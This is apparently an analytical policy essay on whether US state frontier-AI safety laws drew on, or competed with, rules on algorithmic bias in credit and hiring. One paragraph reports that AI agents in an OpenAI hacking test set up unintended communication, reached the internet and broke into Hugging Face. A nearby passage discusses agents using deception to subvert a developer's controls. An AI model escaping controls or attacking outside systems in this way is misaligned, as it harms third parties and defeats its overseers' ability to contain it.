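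Consumer protection law is another likely source. The three states' laws make developers answerable for what they publish, and California and New York can penalize a developer for misleading statements about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework. The FTC has long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as deceiving its customers. The similarity suggests that holding companies to their published commitments suits both fields, though it does not prove that the drafters copied the technique.

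The state frontier laws do not require anyone to explain a decision to the person affected, reconsider it, or measure disparities between groups. The RAISE Act does not create a right for private individuals to sue. It lets the public report incidents, and each release report must include a way to contact the developer, but the Act does not require the developer to reply.

The laws also don't apply what may be the most useful lesson from credit disputes, that regulators learn what causes failures by comparing many small ones. SB 53's drafters limited several types of reportable incident to those that result in harm, and New York uses the same list. OpenAI would not have had to report the accident in which it reversed the sign of a reward, because nobody was hurt.

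A more serious case shows how much may depend on interpretation. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in July 2026, with some safeguards off. The agents, most of which ran on an unreleased model, found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

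No deaths or injuries are known, so the incident would probably count under New York's definition only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply, though this is arguable. The quarterly summaries of internal risks should cover some of what the incident rule misses, but a summary that arrives three months later is too late to be a good warning.

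### New York's financial regulator

New York provides the best evidence for the transfer claim. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have sent developers' safety documents and audit reports to the state's homeland security and emergency services division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text puts the responsible office inside the Department of Financial Services, where it reports to the department's head.

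DFS has experience with automated decisions. In 2021 it reported on complaints that the Apple Card's lending algorithm favoured men, and found no unlawful discrimination. In 2024 it told insurers how to check that AI used in underwriting and pricing does not discriminate unfairly. Asrow (2026), by then acting head of DFS, testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* to having developed that guidance, as well as guidance on AI and cybersecurity and on how virtual currency firms handle complaints. If the transfer claim is right, we should expect to find officials who moved from rules on automated decisions to responsibility for frontier AI, as Asrow did.

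The RAISE Act's distinctive provisions resemble bank supervision more than fairness rules. A large developer must file a statement naming three contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The confidential risk summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only authorised staff may read reports on internal use. Business groups that wanted changes to SB 53 doubted that California's emergency office could protect such information. Financial regulators, by contrast, routinely handle confidential company information, and Narayan proposes that states share the reports through a platform these regulators already use.

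These advantages are real, and they answer part of the earlier worry that adverse action notices offer no model for confidential disclosure. But New York would have most of them even if DFS had never asked an insurer about discrimination. Choosing DFS as administrator also did not bring in the 72-hour deadline from its cybersecurity rule, because the legislature had passed a bill with that deadline months before the state settled on DFS.

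The office's powers are also modest. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes. The yearly penalty is about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and less than the $547,500 a year that New York City can fine an employer for one continuing breach of its hiring law. The attorney general can seek more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act lets the office write rules requiring more information, but does not expressly let it inspect a developer or test a model.

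Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a stronger kind of registration in 2023. Developers would register each advanced model and tell the government confidentially how they had trained it, what tests they had run and what they knew of its risks. Companies that buy AI services would have to check that the model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. New York registers the company and asks who owns it, which helps the state contact the company but reveals little about the model.

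We do not yet know how much of DFS's expertise the office will use. Asrow described the planned Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which now handles registration, as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS". If its staff work apart from the insurance and banking examiners, the two groups may share offices and leadership but little expertise. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in late September, just over three months before developers must register.

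New York's attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, will lead it. That division handles matters such as consumer fraud and antitrust, while another part of the office handles civil rights cases. The state is placing testing in a separate research centre, newly created at Binghamton University, that will use computing power from a state research programme, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

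The New York example is therefore evidence that knowledge transfers through senior staff and supervisory habits, but it shows no sign of transfer through audit methods. Some knowledge is also moving the other way, from frontier AI to finance. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the state has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments. Kapoor and colleagues want this kind of resilience.

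### The FTC's questions for developers

For decades the FTC has enforced equal credit and credit reporting rules, including people's right to correct their credit files, mainly against companies other than banks. It is now also investigating safety incidents at frontier AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

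The inquiry relies on the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which Congress granted in 1938, decades before it passed the FCRA in 1970 and ECOA in 1974. The FTC could have sent the same subpoenas without either law. Credit work may have helped its investigators maintain their skills, but the public does not know whether any of them are on this case.

The inquiry better supports a weaker claim, that a broad power to demand records is useful against many kinds of company. Arnold and Toner's powers channel works in this sense. But the FTC's authority fits catastrophic risk awkwardly. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The agency can more easily punish a developer for misleading customers about its safeguards than for taking a small, honestly disclosed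 risk of a pandemic. The FTC has not announced findings against either company.

### Capacity that came from elsewhere

The UK built AISI, its main AI testing body, without the country's equality or data protection regulators. AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. According to the taskforce's first progress report, the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. The taskforce then recruited researchers from AI companies and universities.

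The UK already had a data protection regulator with years of experience of automated decisions and an equality commission with powers over discrimination. The taskforce did not need their expertise to test frontier models, because it could hire people who had built or studied such models. However, AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers to give it access. The UK's experience shows that a government can hire people with testing skills directly, but it shows much less about how a government can get the power to make developers act on the results.

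On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which come from national security law, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. No action under a credit or hiring law has taken a frontier model off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

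The Commerce Department could act within days because Congress had already given it broad authority over technology exports, for reasons unrelated to loans or jobs. This is a counterexample to the view that governments must learn on smaller problems before they can act on large ones. It does not show how to regulate well, though, because a government needs evidence of what a model can do to decide whether to withdraw it, and an export-control power does not supply that evidence.

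### Bias auditors and frontier audits

The best-known outside testers of frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, both grew out of research on AI safety rather than the auditing of hiring tools. They test for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. We might most expect the two fields to share people in auditing, because New York City's hiring law created paid work for AI auditors from 2023. Some firms that audit hiring tools also sell tests of language models, but they have not become prominent in testing for catastrophic risk.

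Nearly two years after the city began to enforce its bias audit law, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objected to the RAISE bill partly because there might be too few independent auditors to check compliance. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replied that complaints about scarce resources apply to almost any law. The reply is fair, but it gives no evidence that bias audits had produced enough auditors for this work.

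New York later dropped the audits from the RAISE Act, and California removed from SB 53 an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. The Assembly committee says California made the amendments in response to opponents' concerns, so we can't conclude that a shortage of auditors was the reason.

Illinois kept the audit requirement, and its rules avoid several mistakes in New York City's hiring law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that an auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, that the auditor and developer may not have financial interests in each other, and that payment may not depend on the result. New York City requires auditors to be independent but doesn't require any particular competence. Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins'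 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

These provisions may reflect lessons from bias audits, but a drafter could have taken them all from the rules for auditors of public companies. The competence requirement also makes it harder for bias auditors to move into frontier AI auditing, because someone experienced in calculating impact ratios would have to learn a good deal about weapons risks and model security before qualifying.

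The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and an undemanding framework is easier to comply with. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a company whose model is dangerous, much as an employer can comply with Local Law 144 whatever its bias audit finds. The Illinois auditor can at least examine internal controls, which the city's table of selection rates does not cover. The state receives only the redacted report, so anyone who wants to recheck an audit will need the full version that the developer keeps.

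### Who supported SB 53

The coalition behind SB 53 was broader than the AI safety movement. The California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors: Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI policy, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues. More than 50 organisations registered support, including the state's union federation, Oakland Privacy, several children's organisations and AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. This is some evidence for Arnold and Toner's view that people can support the same AI rule for different reasons.

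The supporters are not a coalition that civil rights groups built over hiring or credit. The NAACP and the ACLU both work on algorithmic discrimination, but neither is listed as a supporter or an opponent. We can't tell from a list of names how hard anyone lobbied.

The closest connection may be the legislators who worked on both kinds of law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's leading bill on automated decisions, also chaired the Assembly committee that approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to none. Members and staff who had spent several sessions on automated decisions presumably found a frontier AI bill easier to understand. This benefit is hard to measure, because the people involved don't change jobs and their skill doesn't show in the text of the law.

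### New York City's control of its own AI

If an early audit law builds wider capacity to govern AI, New York City should by now be unusually good at it. The State Comptroller has checked how well the city's agencies control their own use of AI. A 2023 audit, covering January 2019 to November 2022, sampled agencies including the police and the education department and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Local Law 144, the city's audit law, came into force in mid-2023, so a 2026 follow-up gives a rough before-and-after comparison.

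City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations by April 2026. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for complaints from the public. Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments were often voluntary.

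Self-reporting and the lack of a full list also weakened Local Law 144, the city's hiring law, so the city had the chance to learn from it. The city's annual report in March did list a record number of algorithmic tools, and the City Council has required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools and take complaints. That office was due by June 2026, and the budget includes six positions for it, but the city has announced little else about its work.

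The comparison is only a weak test. DCWP enforces the hiring law on private employers, while the city's technology office manages most of its policy on AI in government, so one office could learn a lot without telling the other. We also can't know how the city would have done without Local Law 144. New York State is a crude comparison. The Comptroller found in 2025 that the state also lacked an effective framework for AI in its agencies, so the city does not seem to have gained a clear lead over the state from its audit law.

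The Comptroller's office may have learned the most. It has examined AI governance twice in the city and once in state agencies, and it has examined DCWP's enforcement of the hiring law once. Its staff could recheck DIGIT's work as they rechecked DCWP's. Some of the capacity built through the hiring law would then help oversee frontier AI, through a general auditor that neither law created.

### Few laws, and not independent ones

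California, New York and Illinois all had state or local rules on automated hiring decisions before they passed frontier laws. A supporter of transfer could argue that this is probably not a coincidence. Suppose that six of the 50 states had such rules (an invented figure) and that three states picked at random then passed frontier laws. The chance that all three would be among the six is (6 × 5 × 4)/(50 × 49 × 48), or one in 980.

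But states do not pass laws at random. Suppose only ten legislatures are inclined to regulate technology, because their states are rich, have many technology workers or elect politicians who favour regulation, and the six are among them. The chance is then (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or one in six, even if nobody learned anything from the hiring rules.

The three laws are also closer to one observation than to three, because they were not written independently. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that New York's governor pushed to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 after the legislature had passed it. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that SB 315 follows the California and New York laws. Illinois thus took most of its frontier law from other states' statutes, and it could have done so without any hiring rules of its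 own.

Colorado's 2024 law went furthest against algorithmic discrimination by AI, but the law firm Akerman notes that the state repealed it before it took effect and passed a more limited one. No agency gained experience from enforcing the original, so Colorado can't serve as a fourth case for judging what such experience is worth.

A better test will be possible after 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. DIGIT and California's emergency office will then receive similar reports from many of the same companies, but only DIGIT is part of a regulator that has dealt with automated decisions. Researchers could compare how often each office asks developers for more information, and how many omissions an outside reviewer finds in the reports each office accepted. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because DIGIT also has its own funding from developers and wider powers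 to write rules.

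## Whether one agenda crowds out the other

Frontier AI laws took little from credit and hiring law, but the two agendas could compete for voters, legislators and money, as the diversion claim holds. Researchers have used large experiments to test the part of this claim about public opinion. The evidence on legislatures is thinner and comes mostly from what happened to particular bills, especially in Colorado.

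### Headlines about catastrophe

In 2023 many critics complained that talk of human extinction distracted from harms such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

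One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

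The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The diversion claim depends on whether the same headlines lowered ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
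| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

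Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses significance after the adjustment. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably look significant by chance alone. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the experiment rules out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The two experiments also differed in design. Half the participants in the second were British, and each of them rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third rated every statement.

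This is good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not make people care less about present harms, at least immediately afterwards. But a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a committee chair with time for only one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise finds that the result counts against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

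The experiments also test only one direction. People who want frontier rules fear that bias laws use up support for those rules. Testing this would mean measuring whether headlines about biased decisions lower concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read about immediate risks and published their data, but in their article they analyse only the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Someone could probably use the data to run the missing test in a few days.

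### What makes people act, and who gets the grants

People who worry about both kinds of risk may still act on only one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which people had to choose between messages. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, ran it in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

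Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and only fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, a central part of catastrophic AI risk, did moderately well. The test therefore shows that messages about extinction work poorly, but it doesn't show that people will not act on catastrophic risks.

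None of the themes was about refused loans or biased hiring. The closest was inequality, which was among the three weakest, so the test gives no reason to think that safeguards for individual decisions would interest the public more than extinction risk does. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it also cannot show that hearing one message weakens support for another cause.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who consider themselves part of the AI safety community, reach a conclusion close to the transfer claim. They argue that anger over issues such as chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would also help against catastrophe. They admit that it might instead lead only to age limits on chatbots. Their argument starts from concerns about jobs and children, so it doesn't support starting with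 credit decisions.

Studies of attention and money outside the laboratory have mostly tested the same effect as Hoes and Gilardi, whether concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. It cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about catastrophe than to their critics. He used Google searches to estimate whether interest in existential risk lowered interest in present harms and the people who campaign on them. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in copyright seemed to fall and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, seemed to rise, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. The estimates assume that no outside event affected both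 kinds of search at once, which seems unlikely in a year as eventful as 2023.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Campaigners against AI's present harms could evidently still raise money, though we can't tell whether they would have raised more if extinction had stayed out of the news.

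One piece of evidence from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit suggests crowding out. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international forums and national governments were already dealing with bias and job losses. That is a fair reason for the choice, but leaving subjects to others also narrows an agenda.

### Colorado's first law

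Colorado is the best place to look for competition between the two agendas in a legislature, because it spent two years fighting over a single law on automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed that law, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024 (Xikis, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*). It required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The companies would have had to run risk programmes, write impact assessments of the kind Ball criticised, and tell people when AI was helping to decide about a job, a loan or a home. People who were refused could have asked why and, in some cases, appealed.

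The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Polis had signed it reluctantly and set up a task force to revise it, but the members could not agree. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill of amendments about a week before the 2025 session ended. On 5 May, with the technology industry still objecting, he asked a committee to shelve the bill. A union lobbyist complained that the industry had been offered 90% of what it wanted. The head of the state bankers' association said that the amended law would apply to every card payment a bank approved or refused, so banks would have to notify customers each time they blocked a suspected fraud.

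Polis, the attorney general and four other leading Democrats wrote to legislators the same day asking for a delay until January 2027, but it was too late. They tried again in a special session that August. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that the sponsors announced a deal, business groups turned against its liability clause within days, and the legislature settled for a delay. The law's new start date was 30 June 2026.

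On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, arguing that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of all sides, who had pointed out that the legislature might soon replace the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*).

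It did so within three weeks. Rodriguez introduced the new bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of SB 26-189. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said, as quoted in Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

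### What the second law kept

SB 26-189 keeps the duties to explain decisions and let people challenge them, but drops the duty to prevent group disparities. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use an automated tool that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the tool's role in plain language. The person can then ask the company to correct factual errors in the data and have a human review the decision.

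Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 26-189 removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. CFO Dive (2026), a news site for finance executives, notes that the new law no longer refers to algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's older anti-discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, and SB 26-189 sets rules for how courts divide the blame between the developer of a tool and the company that used it. But nobody has to look for a disparity before a plaintiff alleges one, so the law requires least on disparities, the problem applicants have the most trouble detecting themselves.

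Enforcement will be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general must also finish the detailed rules before 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for another 12 months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decision-making tools.

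The suspension in the xAI case may delay enforcement further. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the suspension also covers any replacement law until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the new rules. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December and xAI uses all 28 days, it will file on 28 January. Companies will then face no penalties until 14 days after the judge decides.

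The second law will take effect more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first, and by then no one will have received a notice under either. The long fight delayed and weakened the safeguards.

### A whistleblower bill that ran out of time

It is harder to say whether the fight also kept Colorado from passing a frontier law. The best candidate is HB 25-1212, a 2025 bill to protect employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the public. After amendments, it applied only to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training models within 12 months, roughly the ten largest developers in the world. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and a House committee approved it by 7 votes to 3 on 4 March 2025.

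The most direct sign of competition comes from the business lobby. According to TSS Colorado's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*, business groups on the task force for the 2024 law, including TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, asked to finish that work before legislators added more rules. In effect, opponents of the frontier bill were using a "safeguards first" argument to delay it. If a government chose in good faith to finish safeguards first, anyone who wanted to delay frontier rules could use the same argument until the safeguards were finished, and Colorado's have been unfinished for more than two years.

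The business groups also objected that the bill let workers sue for punitive damages, and Polis opposed it because he thought it would drive technology jobs out of the state. Neither objection depended on the 2024 law.

The calendar offers little evidence that the House ran out of time because of the 2024 law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the bill waited two months for a floor debate after the committee vote. For nearly all of that time, the argument over the 2024 law took place in the task force, not on the House floor. On 5 May the House killed the bill by postponing it to 9 May, two days after the session was due to end.

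The dispute over the AI law reached the House floor on 6 May. Colorado Politics (2025) reports that Representative Brianna Titone kept talking until 11.59 p.m. to defeat another bill that had become part of the dispute, and that the House had to carry the rest of its calendar over to the last day. The fight over safeguards clearly used up legislative time. But the House had postponed the whistleblower bill the day before, so the filibuster cannot have stopped it.

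A single failed bill would be weak evidence of crowding out, because most bills fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whistleblower bill had an 80% chance of failing if there was no crowding out and a 90% chance if the dispute did crowd it out. Someone who began by thinking crowding out was 50% likely should raise that to only 53% on learning that the bill failed.

The people involved do not seem to be rivals either. Rutinel had co-sponsored the 2024 law. FastDemocracy's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado as lobbying for the whistleblower bill, and Robinson testified for SB 26-189 a year later. This is one person in one state, but it is the sort of alliance Arnold and Toner hoped for. The loss to frontier safety was also limited, because California protected whistleblowers at large developers in 2025, and most of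 the companies concerned have staff there.

Frontier risk seems to have disappeared from Colorado's debate in 2026. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, lists no bills on frontier models. At SB 26-189's first Senate hearing, 23 witnesses spoke for civil rights groups, unions, schools, doctors, consumers, businesses or themselves, and none spoke for a group that works mainly on frontier safety (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary for SB26-189*, 2026).

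Lack of time doesn't convincingly explain this, because in the same session the legislature passed a law on chatbots and minors, two on AI in health care, and a bill on using surveillance to set prices and wages, which Polis vetoed. The choice of subjects resembles the Seismic results, in which the topic of children did far better than existential risk. The chatbot law is close to the outcome that Trippenbach and colleagues feared, a response to a vivid harm that does nothing about catastrophe. People who care about frontier models may also have decided that their time was better spent in California and New York.

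### Which rules start first

In 2025, California worked on both rules for automated decisions and a law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 53. The state's privacy agency wrote the automated-decision rules under an existing law, so they did not compete with SB 53 for the legislature's time.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's new law. California's apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. The tool must also "substantially replace" human decisions. A business falls outside the rules if a person who understands the tool's output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. A covered business must notify people before using the tool, tell them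 on request how the tool reached its result, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for some hiring tools that work as intended without unlawful discrimination.

Suppose a firm with 20 employees scores job applications with software, and a manager reads each score beside the applicant's CV before choosing whom to interview. Colorado's law covers the firm if the scores make more than a trivial difference to the result, but California's rules don't, because the firm is too small and the manager is involved. Experiments on human review suggest that the manager could meet all of California's conditions for human involvement and still be unable to tell a good score from a bad one.

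The European Union delayed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools, but not its rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that came into force six days before that date moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. The Commission's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

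| Place | Rules on automated decisions about people | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 for hiring; 1 January 2027 under privacy law | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | None |
| New York | 5 July 2023 for hiring tools, in New York City only | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 for video interviews; 1 January 2026 for employment decisions generally | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
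| European Union | 25 May 2018 under the GDPR; 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring under the AI Act | 2 August 2025 for developers' duties; 2 August 2026 for the Commission's powers |

California's frontier law took effect a year before its privacy rules on automated decisions, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began 28 months before its new duties for credit and hiring tools are due to start. In New York and Illinois, the hiring rules came before the frontier rules. On 1 January 2027, rules on either frontier models or automated decisions take effect in four states, including these three.

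The table leaves out the federal employment and credit statutes of 1964 to 1974, which apply in every state and are decades older than any frontier law. Because these safeguards already exist, "safeguards first" can in practice only mean finishing the newest ones before starting on frontier rules, and neither California nor the EU waited for that.

Differences in whom the rules bind explain this order more simply than the idea that frontier rules are pushing the newer safeguards aside. A frontier law binds a handful of developers, some of which, like Anthropic, support it. Rules on automated decisions bind thousands of banks, employers, insurers and hospitals, and each industry has its own lobby and its own awkward cases, like the blocked card payments in Colorado. Legislatures would probably have found rules on automated decisions hard to pass and easy to postpone even if no one had proposed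 a frontier law. The Commission's stated reason for the European delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

Governors have also resisted bias laws where no frontier law was competing with them. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025. Connecticut's bill, which Rodriguez had used as the model for his own, stalled in 2024 when the governor threatened a veto. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Connecticut passed an act two years later that covers both automated hiring tools and frontier models, so it is at least possible to pursue both agendas in one bill.

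### Budgets, sponsors and federal preemption

There is no direct evidence here that the two agendas compete for money, although public budgets should make that the easiest kind of competition to find. Colorado's legislature estimated in its final analysis that the state's whistleblower bill would have no effect on state spending (Colorado General Assembly (2025)). New York's frontier office charges the developers it oversees, so it need not take money from the city agency that enforces the hiring law. Competition for staff time is more plausible. Colorado's attorney general is writing the rules on automated decisions and on chatbots in one proceeding, and a frontier law would presumably have added to the same lawyers' work. But Colorado has no such law, so we can't observe whether either job would have suffered.

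The sponsors' statements also provide no direct evidence of crowding out. Rodriguez blamed the failure of his 2025 amendments on an industry that had never been regulated, not on interest in frontier risk, and said neither side was happy with the bill. Soper and Rutinel argued for the whistleblower bill on its merits and did not present it as an alternative to the 2024 law.

Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, is the most plausible way for a bias law to damage frontier laws. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. EPIC says that Colorado's law became a prime target for the administration, and that Governor Polis publicly supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A broad moratorium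 would have blocked state frontier laws too, so an unpopular bias law could have led Congress to block both. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

There is no public evidence that anyone in Congress or the states has traded one kind of law for the other in these negotiations. The Colorado lawsuit could even suggest that one kind protects the other. When the Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law, it challenged Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination, although SB 53, California's frontier law, had been in force for almost four months. Perhaps the department would have challenged SB 53 if the Colorado law had not existed, or perhaps the administration simply objected more to the Colorado law.

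## A comparison with finance before and after 2008

Federal preemption has a precedent in mortgage lending. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against abusive mortgages, and within four years the mortgage market had collapsed. Credit also offers a historical test of the claim that safeguards for individual decisions help to govern catastrophic risk. By 2008, US law had required lenders to give applicants reasons for refusals for about 30 years, and some of the agencies that enforced this duty also supervised the banks.

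### From a bad loan to a failing bank

Suppose that in 2005 a mortgage broker persuades the woman with the leaking roof to refinance her house to pay for repairs. The new loan has low payments for two years, then payments she cannot afford, and a penalty if she pays it off early. The lender has little reason to check her income, because it will sell the loan within weeks. In a process called securitisation, an investment bank pools the loan with thousands of others and sells investors securities that entitle them to the borrowers' payments.

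Pooling loans works well against individual bad luck. If 10,000 borrowers each have an independent 5% chance of defaulting, there is about a 98% chance that between 4.5% and 5.5% of them will default. But if they all need house prices to keep rising so that they can refinance before their payments jump, their defaults are not independent. When prices fall, many borrowers default together, and their houses sell for less than the borrowers owe.

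Suppose a quarter of the loans in such pools default and investors recover half the money owed on them. The pools lose 12.5% of their value, so a firm with 30% of its assets in these pools loses 3.75% of its total assets. If the firm borrowed 97% of the money it invests, that loss exceeds its own capital, which is the remaining 3%.

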